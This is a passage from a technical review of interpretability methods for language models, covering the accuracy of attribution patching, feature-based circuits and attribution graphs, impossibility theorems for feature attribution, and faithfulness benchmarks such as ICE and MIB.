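| Pythia-410M, name swap | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, name swap | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, name swap | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, name swap | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |
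| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |

On the name swap, five steps removed most of the error in every model except Pythia-410M, where a single step overshot badly. On the factual task, errors stayed large in all the models. The task seems to matter more than model size.

The factual results are puzzling because integrated gradients moved only one head at a time here, so with enough steps it should converge to the exact effect. Yet its error stayed at 41% to 64% in the two models with a figure for it in the table, almost the same as with five correction steps. On the name swap with Pythia-410M, 35 steps were no better than 10. The functions may change very abruptly along these paths. The estimates and the activation patching runs may also not have made exactly the same change, in which case no correction of this kind could eliminate the error.

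The correction also takes a lot of computation. One step takes two backward passes per head and five steps take ten, whereas activation patching takes one forward pass per head and gives the exact effect. Zhang and Wang needed those exact effects to measure the errors, even for the largest models. To save time, they suggest correcting only the heads with high reliability scores, and report that this gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. But R already contains the second-order term, so computing R for every head also computes the one-step correction. For most users, patching the doubtful heads directly would be simpler.

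The analysis is more useful for explaining the errors. Second derivatives of the activation function at a neuron hardly correlated with those of the whole network (0.04), so the errors come mainly from how later layers respond. One attention head in GPT-2 Small that detects repeated names ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching. Its reliability score of 1.32 was a clear sign that the estimate was unreliable, and the correction moved the head up to 12th.

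The score is less precise as a general warning of inaccurate estimates. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. Another option is to change the rules for the backward pass, but GIM, which does this, estimated the effects of single heads less accurately than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks.

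### A robot model where the estimates failed

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) tested attribution patching on two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, and found that how badly the method can do depends on the model. They changed the instruction in several ways, such as swapping "left" and "right", replacing a word with a synonym or deleting the whole text. They scored the attention output of each layer in the part of the model that generates movements, then checked a selection of layers by activation patching.

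| Model | Correlation between estimate and true effect | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| π0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |

For π0.5, neither correlation differed significantly from zero. The worst errors came from reversed directions, for which attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any change, while activation patching found a negative one. Leaving out the directional changes raised the rank correlation from 0.097 to 0.251, but the ordinary correlation only from 0.089 to 0.097, so they accounted for only part of the disagreement between the two methods.

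Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear effects build up over the layers that follow a patch. Both Nanda and Kramár et al. also expected more trouble with large components such as entire layer outputs. Component size can't be the whole explanation, since the same test on GR00T N1.7 worked well. The two models differ in too many ways to identify the cause. Without the activation patching runs, the scores for π0.5 would have looked as credible as the others.

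### From neurons to learned features

Even exact scores are hard to interpret when the components have no clear meaning. In the earlier example with two hidden units, a = u + v and b = u − v, the past tense (v) changed both units' scores although the target depended only on the plural (u).

Sparse autoencoders are small networks that try to learn directions such as u and v from data. They rewrite an activation vector a as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned collection:

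a = Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ + e

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how active the feature is, and e is the error, the part that the features do not reproduce. Only a few features are active at any one time. The attribution patching score follows from the chain rule:

score of feature i = (fᵢ′ − fᵢ) · (dᵢ · ∂M/∂a)

In the example with a and b, the target is (a + b)/2, so its slopes are (½, ½). If the autoencoder has found the right directions, u has direction (1, 1) and a slope of 1, while v has direction (1, −1) and a slope of 0. The tense no longer affects the scores. The error vector gets a score in the same way, and all the scores for a layer then add up to the score of the whole activation.

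In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues built circuits from such features instead of heads and neurons. They kept the features with the largest estimated effects on a behaviour, then scored the connections between them. Jafari and colleagues note that this work relied on integrated gradients for more accurate estimates.

Fast estimates are more attractive for features than for neurons, because an autoencoder usually has many more features than the layer has neurons. Wulff and Cangelosi describe activation patching as prohibitive at this scale. But Kramár and colleagues point out that most features are inactive on any given prompt, and a feature that is inactive on both prompts has no effect to measure. In one successful autoencoder for a layer of about 500 neurons, only 10 to 20 features were active per token. Patching just those would take fewer runs than patching every neuron.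 Larger models may need more active features, which would reduce this advantage.

### Attribution graphs

The feature scores above still depend on a gradient through a nonlinear model. Anthropic's attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues described in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), use a modified model in which the effect of one feature on the next is linear. This model contains transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP block's output from its input, so their features can replace the block's neurons. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones.

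To build a graph for one prompt, a program does the following:

1. Run the original model and store its attention weights and the divisors used for normalisation.
2. Replace the MLP blocks with transcoder features. Add an error vector wherever the features fail to reproduce the original output.
3. Hold the stored attention weights and divisors constant.
4. From each active feature, run a backward pass to find how much every earlier feature, token embedding and error vector contributed to it.
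5. Do the same for the chosen logits, and remove the weakest nodes and edges.

With the weights and divisors fixed, only additions and multiplications by constants remain between two features. The total input of a feature t, before its activation function, is then

input of t = constant + Σₛ (activation of s) × wₛₜ

where s runs over everything earlier that feeds into t. Each term of the sum is one edge of the graph. For instance, suppose feature s has an activation of 4, and one unit of it contributes 3 to the input of t before attention and normalisation. If an attention head passes this on with a weight of 0.5 and the divisor is 2, then wₛₜ = 3 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.75 and the edge is 4 × 0.75 = 3. Halving the activation of s would lower the input of t by exactly 1.5, as long as the weight and the divisor stay the same.

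Gradient × activation is therefore exact for a single edge. In an ordinary transformer, saturation, products and normalisation cause errors, but the program has removed or frozen these operations between two features. Errors can still occur over paths of several edges, because each feature has its own activation function. If the input of t falls below its threshold, t switches off, and reducing the input further has no effect on anything downstream.

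### What the graphs leave out

The largest omission is why attention heads attend where they do. In the prompt about John and Mary, a graph can show that a head carried information from "Mary" to the final position and raised the logit of "Mary", but not why the head attended to "Mary" instead of "John", because the attention weights are constants. The model's answer in this task depends on where the head attends. If someone changed the second subject to "Mary", the real model's attention could move to "John", but the frozen weights would not change. To study what determines attention, researchers have to patch the queries and keys in the original model or score them separately, as AtP* does. Freezing the divisors also hides any effect that a feature has by changing the size of the residual stream.

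Error vectors leave another gap in the explanation. A graph can show that an error vector contributed strongly to the answer, but the vector has no features to interpret, so the graph can't explain the contribution any further. The same is true of the error terms in sparse feature circuits.

Adding the errors also makes the replacement produce exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt, however poor the features are, so the match is not evidence that the model computes its answer the way the graph shows. A better test is to suppress or amplify a feature in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as predicted. This test does not freeze attention, so it can also reveal effects that are missing from the graph.

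Finally, a graph contains only active features, although an inactive one can be important. Suppose a feature for "John" receives an input of 1 from the names in the prompt and −2 from a feature that detects repeated names. Its total input is −1, so it stays inactive, and the graph omits both the feature and the edge that suppressed it. The feature would be active on a prompt with no repeated name, so comparing the two prompts would reveal it.

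## 2022 to 2026: what theorems and benchmarks say the scores are worth

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that changing a feature can change the output even when the feature's score is zero. The result covers Shapley values, integrated gradients (IG) and any other method that satisfies completeness and a form of linearity: if a function is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature must get the score that its own function would give it alone. Ruishan Liu and colleagues (2021) had assumed otherwise in their work on cancer trials, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results.

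### Equal scores, opposite slopes

Take a single feature, with the baseline at 0 and the input at 1. Completeness then fixes the score at f(1) − f(0), whatever the function does in between:

| Function | f(0) | f(1) | Score | Slope at the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: 2x up to 0.75, then 3 − 2x | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| C: 1 − x up to 0.5, then x | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A and B get the same score, although a small increase in x raises A and lowers B. C is identical to A when x is at least 0.5, but its score is 0.

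Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the input and any attribution score, some function has both. This function behaves as required close to the input, then rises or falls on the way to the baseline by whatever amount produces the score. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because a function of many features may use only one of them.

The theorem requires at least part of the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood that the question is about, and the class of possible models to be rich enough to contain functions like these. ReLU networks of moderate size meet the second condition.

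Suppose a user has to decide from the scores alone whether the output rises or falls with a feature. Let p be the chance of a correct answer on the rising function where the user does worst, and q the same for falling functions. The theorem states that

p + q ≤ 1

for every decision rule. Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½, and always answering "rising" gives 1 + 0, so in the worst case the scores are no better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues apply this to three questions:

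- Local sensitivity: does a small change in the feature affect the output?
- Recourse: should a person raise or lower a feature, such as a credit score, to get a better result?
- Spurious features: does the output depend on something it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray?

For small enough changes, the plain gradient is a perfect answer to the first question. In the worked network at (1, 1), IG gives each token 0.5, but the gradient is correctly 0 because a small change in either token has no effect on F.

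### What the theorem leaves open

The scores for A, B and C correctly measure how much higher the output is at the input than at the baseline, but the theorem concerns changes to the input that stop short of the baseline.

It is also a worst-case result, so it can't show how often scores mislead for ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied the average case. For functions axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the score and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time.

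They then tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output rose or fell and how much it varied. IG and Shapley values performed about as well as random guessing in almost every test of recourse and spurious features. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method performed about as well as guessing.

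These tests favour local methods because both questions concern changes near the input. Even so, the gradient, which is a local method, failed on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the tabular networks were simpler, which would keep their gradients accurate farther from the input.

Their remedy is to define the task precisely and then query the model. To test whether a feature matters within a distance δ, a program can try n random values in that range. If the output changes by at least ε somewhere and its slope never exceeds L, the chance of detecting the change is at least

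1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries give a 92% chance of success. For ten features that may interact, Bilodeau and colleagues' method needs roughly 20,000 queries to exceed 90%, because the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. Questions about removing text often take fewer queries, since testing the deletion of one sentence takes a single extra run.

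### Correlated features and retraining

A later impossibility claim concerns a different problem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by their overall importance to a model when some features are strongly correlated. They argue that no ranking can have all three of these properties:

- It is faithful, meaning that it reflects the model it describes.
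- It is stable, meaning that it stays the same when someone retrains the model with another random seed.
- It is complete, which here means that it ranks every pair of features without ties.

The proof assumes that training can produce equally good models that rely on two correlated features to different degrees. In a credit model, for example, income may rank first after one training run and the debt-to-income ratio after another. No single ranking can then be both faithful to each model and stable across runs. Averaging the importance scores of many models gives a stable ranking, but with ties. Caraker and colleagues report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

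They checked their proofs with Lean, a program for verifying mathematics. This confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold for a given dataset. The result matters little to someone explaining one finished language model, who does not need the ranking to stay the same after retraining. Their preprint says the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues proves that completeness and linearity "cannot coexist", which is wrong because IG has both properties.

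### Deleting tokens and keeping tokens

Researchers also usually test token scores by querying the model. The ERASER benchmark, which DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020, combines two such tests. Comprehensiveness, which Edin and colleagues used for GIM, removes the highest-scoring tokens, and sufficiency keeps only those tokens. The two tests can give conflicting results, as removing and restoring tokens did on the worked network.

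Both tests feed the model incomplete text, so they share ablation's problem with unfamiliar inputs. Zhao and Shan (2024) tried to reduce it by using the scores as probabilities. Their retention test, Soft-NS, keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to the token's score and otherwise replaces it with zeros. Their removal test, Soft-NC, is more likely to remove tokens with high scores.

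Both tests compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change, using the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If D is this distance and D₀ is the distance after replacing the whole input with zeros,

Soft-NS = (D₀ − D)/D₀, or 0 if this is negative

Soft-NC = D/D₀

where each test uses its own D. The second ratio can become very large when D₀ is small. Since D is never more than 1, this definition allows HETA's score of 10.3 only if blanking the whole input changed the prediction by less than 0.1. A high average may therefore come from a few cases where the input hardly mattered.

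### Controlling how much text remains

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found another flaw in these tests. A method with larger scores keeps more tokens in the retention test, so it can get a better result without choosing better tokens. On film reviews with Llama, random scores reached a Soft-NS of 0.132, ahead of IG at 0.089 and attention weights at 0.052. The random scores kept 80 tokens on average, while IG kept 18.

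Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. Suppose one method gives two tokens scores of 0.64 and 0.16, and another gives them 0.8 and 0.4. The first keeps 0.8 tokens on average and the second keeps 1.2. For π = 0.6, the first method needs α = ½, which turns its scores into 0.8 and 0.4, so the two methods now get the same result. They repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and measure the area under the curve.

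They compared eight methods and random scores on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Three of the methods are new here. Value zeroing sets a token's value vectors to zero and measures the effect, ReAGent replaces words with suggestions from a second language model, and Grad-ELLM, which is Huang and Chan's own, combines gradients with attention. These were the winners on the two models:

| Dataset | Best at retention | Best at removal |
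|---|---|---|
| IMDb, film reviews | Attention; value zeroing | Grad-ELLM; DeepLIFT |
| SST-2, film reviews | Value zeroing on both | Grad-ELLM; random scores |
| BoolQ, yes/no questions | Plain gradient; ReAGent | Grad-ELLM; plain gradient |
| TellMeWhy, open answers | IG; value zeroing | DeepLIFT; attention and value zeroing tied |
| WikiBio, biographies | DeepLIFT and IG tied; plain gradient | Value zeroing on both |

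No method is consistently best. On retention, every method beat random scores on average, but most were within about 0.01 of the best. On removal, random scores had a higher average than attention, value zeroing and ReAGent for one model. For the other model, random scores beat gradient × input and the plain gradient, and tied with IG.

Grad-ELLM had the best removal average on both models. On one of them, its lead depends on BoolQ, where it scored 2.4, while no result on the other datasets exceeded 0.82. Value zeroing, attention and DeepLIFT would all have been ahead without BoolQ. The lead may therefore come from the same small denominators that can inflate the original measure.

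The correction makes comparisons fairer but leaves other problems. The inputs still contain zero vectors in the middle of sentences. The scores must also lie between 0 and 1 to serve as probabilities, so the tests can't show whether a token supported or opposed the prediction.

### Comparing with random tokens

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compare each explanation with random choices of the same size. The procedure for one text is:

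1. Keep the highest-scoring 20% of the tokens and change the rest.
2. Measure how much of the prediction survives, on a scale where 0 is the model's score on an empty text and 1 is its score on the full text.
3. Do the same for 50 random selections of the same number of tokens.
4. Record the win rate, which is the share of random selections that the explanation beats.

A useless explanation should have a win rate of about 50%. Basu and Chakraborty run the test by either deleting the tokens outside the explanation or replacing them with tokens from other texts. In their example, the text is "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" and the explanation consists of "gorgeous" and "seductive". The model's score for a positive review is 0.78 on the full text and 0.50 on an empty one. With the other words deleted, the score is 0.72, so (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 79% of the prediction is retained, and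 the win rate is 92%. With the other words replaced, 39% is retained and the win rate is 68%.

They tested attention weights and a gradient method on seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each cell below gives the win rate under deletion in per cent, first for attention and then for the gradient:

| Model | SST-2 | IMDb | e-SNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 56.0 | 44.0 / 42.6 | 64.0 / 29.5 | 70.8 / 48.7 |
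| Llama-3.2 | 53.2 / 42.4 | 71.3 / 68.6 | 86.4 / 83.7 | 56.0 / 44.2 |
| Llama-3.1 | 53.2 / 46.0 | 52.5 / 47.4 | 85.2 / 97.2 | 47.5 / 42.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4 / 55.4 | 94.9 / 91.4 | 77.3 / 53.9 | 62.2 / 55.1 |
| Mistral | 57.5 / 47.4 | 83.8 / 78.4 | 71.1 / 50.7 | 51.7 / 60.7 |

SST-2 and IMDb contain film reviews, e-SNLI contains pairs of sentences labelled by how they are related, and AG News contains articles labelled by topic. Attention beat the gradient in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, which is surprising given the objections to attention weights. Where the gradient did worse than random tokens, it had mostly given its highest scores to function words at the start of the text. In all, 18 of the 56 win rates under deletion were below 50%. The study did not include IG, DeepLIFT or the newer backward rules.

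Replacing tokens instead of deleting them can reverse the result. For Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, attention fell from 86.4% to 42.6%, while the gradient stayed at about 83%. On IMDb, attention on the same model rose from 71.3% to 91.8%, perhaps because deleting four-fifths of a long review leaves very strange text. Switching the procedure moved 5 of the 28 attention tests across Basu and Chakraborty's 55% threshold for positive evidence. They recommend reporting both results and having more confidence when the two agree, as with attention on Qwen with e-SNLI, which scored 77.3% and 77.5%.

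Comparisons with random choices also show that a high raw score can mean little. In a related test on steps of written reasoning, removing the steps that a 70-billion-parameter Llama supposedly relied on gave a comprehensiveness of 0.96 on AG News. The win rate was only 36%, meaning that removing random steps usually did at least as much damage.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Tests of internal scores can avoid some of the broken text, because another prompt can supply replacement activations. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), from Mueller and colleagues (2025), uses this approach. Its circuit track has 12 combinations of four models and several tasks, including the name task with John and Mary, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Researchers submit a ranking of components or edges. The benchmark keeps the top k, patches all the others with activations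 from a second prompt, and computes

faithfulness(k) = (M(top k kept) − M(none kept)) / (M(all kept) − M(none kept))

where M is the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. It does this for ten sizes, from 0.1% of the components to all of them. The final score, CPR (circuit performance ratio), is the area under the resulting curve.

Circuits that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of about 1, but higher scores are possible. On the worked network, keeping h₁ and resetting h₂ to 0 raises F from 1 to 2, so the faithfulness of h₁ alone is 2. Leaving out components that oppose the answer raises the score, even though the model uses them to compute it. Another weakness, which Arora and colleagues point out, is that the area has a linear scale, so half of it comes from circuits with more than half of the components. Even a random ranking gets about 0.25 there.

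They therefore added a measure called compactness, which counts how often the right answer still has a higher logit than the wrong one. It uses a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits more weight.

Arora and colleagues also tuned and reran several gradient methods on the benchmark. Expected gradients and AttnLRP were among the strong ones, and they ranked components similarly to patching them one at a time. The weaker gradient methods ranked attention heads in much the same order but disagreed about MLP blocks. This fits the results for RelP, where the plain gradient was often accurate for attention outputs and poor for MLP outputs.

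EAP-IG scores need not add up as conductances do, but the two methods agreed closely on MIB, so this flaw seems to matter little there.

### Matryoshka Attribution: learning the order

Arora and colleagues' own method, Matryoshka Attribution (September 2026), trains the scores on nearly the same task that the benchmark measures. The model stays frozen, and the procedure is:

1. Give every component a score of 0.
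2. Draw a random budget k, the number of components to keep.
3. Add the same constant c to every score and apply the sigmoid function. Choose c so that the resulting weights, which lie between 0 and 1, add up to k.
4. Run the model on a pair of prompts. Each component's activation is a mixture of its own value and its value from the other prompt, in proportion to its weight.
5. Compute the gradient of the result with respect to the scores and adjust them to favour the right answer.
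6. Repeat with new budgets and prompts.

The budgets vary, so one training run produces a ranking for every circuit size. Each smaller circuit is contained in the larger ones. Earlier methods that learned which components to keep usually needed a separate run for each size.

The first update is closely related to the older methods. All scores are 0 at the start, so with N components every weight is t = k/N. With plain gradient descent, the change in a component's score is proportional to

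t(1 − t) × (effect of the component − average effect)

where the effect is the slope times the difference between the two activations. This is gradient × input relative to another prompt, minus the average over all components.

On the worked network, the budget for the two neurons can only be 1, so both weights start at ½. The effects of h₁ and h₂ are 2 and −1, with an average of 0.5. The first update is therefore proportional to ¼ × 1.5 = 0.375 for h₁ and −0.375 for h₂. If the components are the two tokens instead, their effects are equal and both scores stay at 0. These zeros mean only that neither token ranks above the other, not that the tokens are unimportant.

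Averaging the first update over all budgets moves t from 0 to 1, which gives a version of integrated gradients. The factor t(1 − t) gives the middle of the path more weight than the ends, but another distribution of budgets can make the weights equal. Later updates differ because the components no longer have the same weight. The method then measures each component's effect in a model that mostly keeps the high-ranking components and patches the low-ranking ones. The relationship to integrated gradients also depends on the optimiser. With the usual settings of Adam, which Arora and colleagues mostly used, the first step can depend on the signs of the effects but not their size.

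Training a ranking of heads and MLP blocks took 500 backward passes per task. Integrated gradients with ten steps took 1,000 to 10,000, depending on the number of examples.

Matryoshka Attribution ranked first on MIB's official leaderboard for edges, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. A score of 5.6 means that its circuits produced, on average, a logit difference more than five times that of the full model, so they exaggerate the model's preference for the right answer instead of reproducing it. The method probably also had some advantage because its training maximises the same logit difference that the benchmark measures, although the test prompts were new.

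The lead was less clear on compactness, where the method was ahead of IG or just behind it, depending on the type of component. Training more often with small budgets put it ahead of IG but lowered its CPR.

### The reply to the theorem

Arora and colleagues argue that Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not apply to the Arora method, which is neither complete nor linear. Adding 10 to every score changes the total but not the ranking, so the total has no meaning. With only one component, the weight always equals the budget, so the score stays at 0 whatever the component does. Arora and colleagues also present their method as an example of the recommended remedy, because it optimises a stated task.

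The first point is correct but proves little, because the theorem shows that complete and linear methods can fail, and other methods can fail too. The second point is stronger, provided the loss matches the user's question. A ranking trained to preserve an answer identifies components worth keeping, but it doesn't predict how the output would respond to a small change in one of them, which is the kind of question the theorem covers. The scores also apply to a whole dataset, so they cannot explain a single prediction.

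### Are the circuits specific to their tasks?

A circuit can do well on these tests and still reveal little about the task, for example if the model needs the same components for every task. Li and Subramani tested this with EAP-IG and RelP on six tasks and five language models. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the top-scoring 10% of components as that prompt's circuit. They then defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of its prompts' circuits.

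They first measured consistency, the share of a prompt's circuit that belonged to the task's circuit:

| Parts of the circuit | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Single MLP neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |

The figures are medians over models and tasks. The important heads and blocks recurred from prompt to prompt, but most of the important neurons changed. Switching off a task's circuit usually lowered accuracy more than switching off a random set of the same size and composition. Logic problems were an exception, because their components recurred but switching them off lowered accuracy little more than switching off the random set.

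To measure specificity, Li and Subramani switched off each task's circuit and tested the model on the other tasks. For circuits of heads and blocks found with EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With RelP, the difference was 5.4 points. Neuron circuits were much more specific, since removing one damaged its own task far more than any other.

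Overlap between circuits explains much of this. Li and Subramani divided the number of components that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. This ratio averaged 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits of heads and blocks for two different tasks, but only 0.23 between EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

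Most of the shared components were MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks are about 4% of the components but up to 41% of a circuit, and in the two Gemma 2 models they make up more than 90% of the EAP-IG circuits. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks may need the same block for different reasons, and removing the whole block then damages both.

These results also affect how to interpret transfer between tasks. Arora and colleagues found that a ranking learned on subtraction worked well on addition and on arithmetic with months, which they took as evidence that their scores generalise. But if circuits for unrelated tasks share most of their components, the ranking might transfer to those tasks too, so the evidence would be stronger if the ranking worked poorly on unrelated tasks.

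Removing one ability from a model involves a trade-off between consistency across prompts and specificity to that ability. Removing a circuit of heads and blocks is likely to damage other abilities about as much as the target. A circuit of neurons is more selective, but it contains only about 4% of the neurons that scored highly on a typical prompt. Li and Subramani found preliminary evidence that circuits of learned features also fail to be both consistent and specific.
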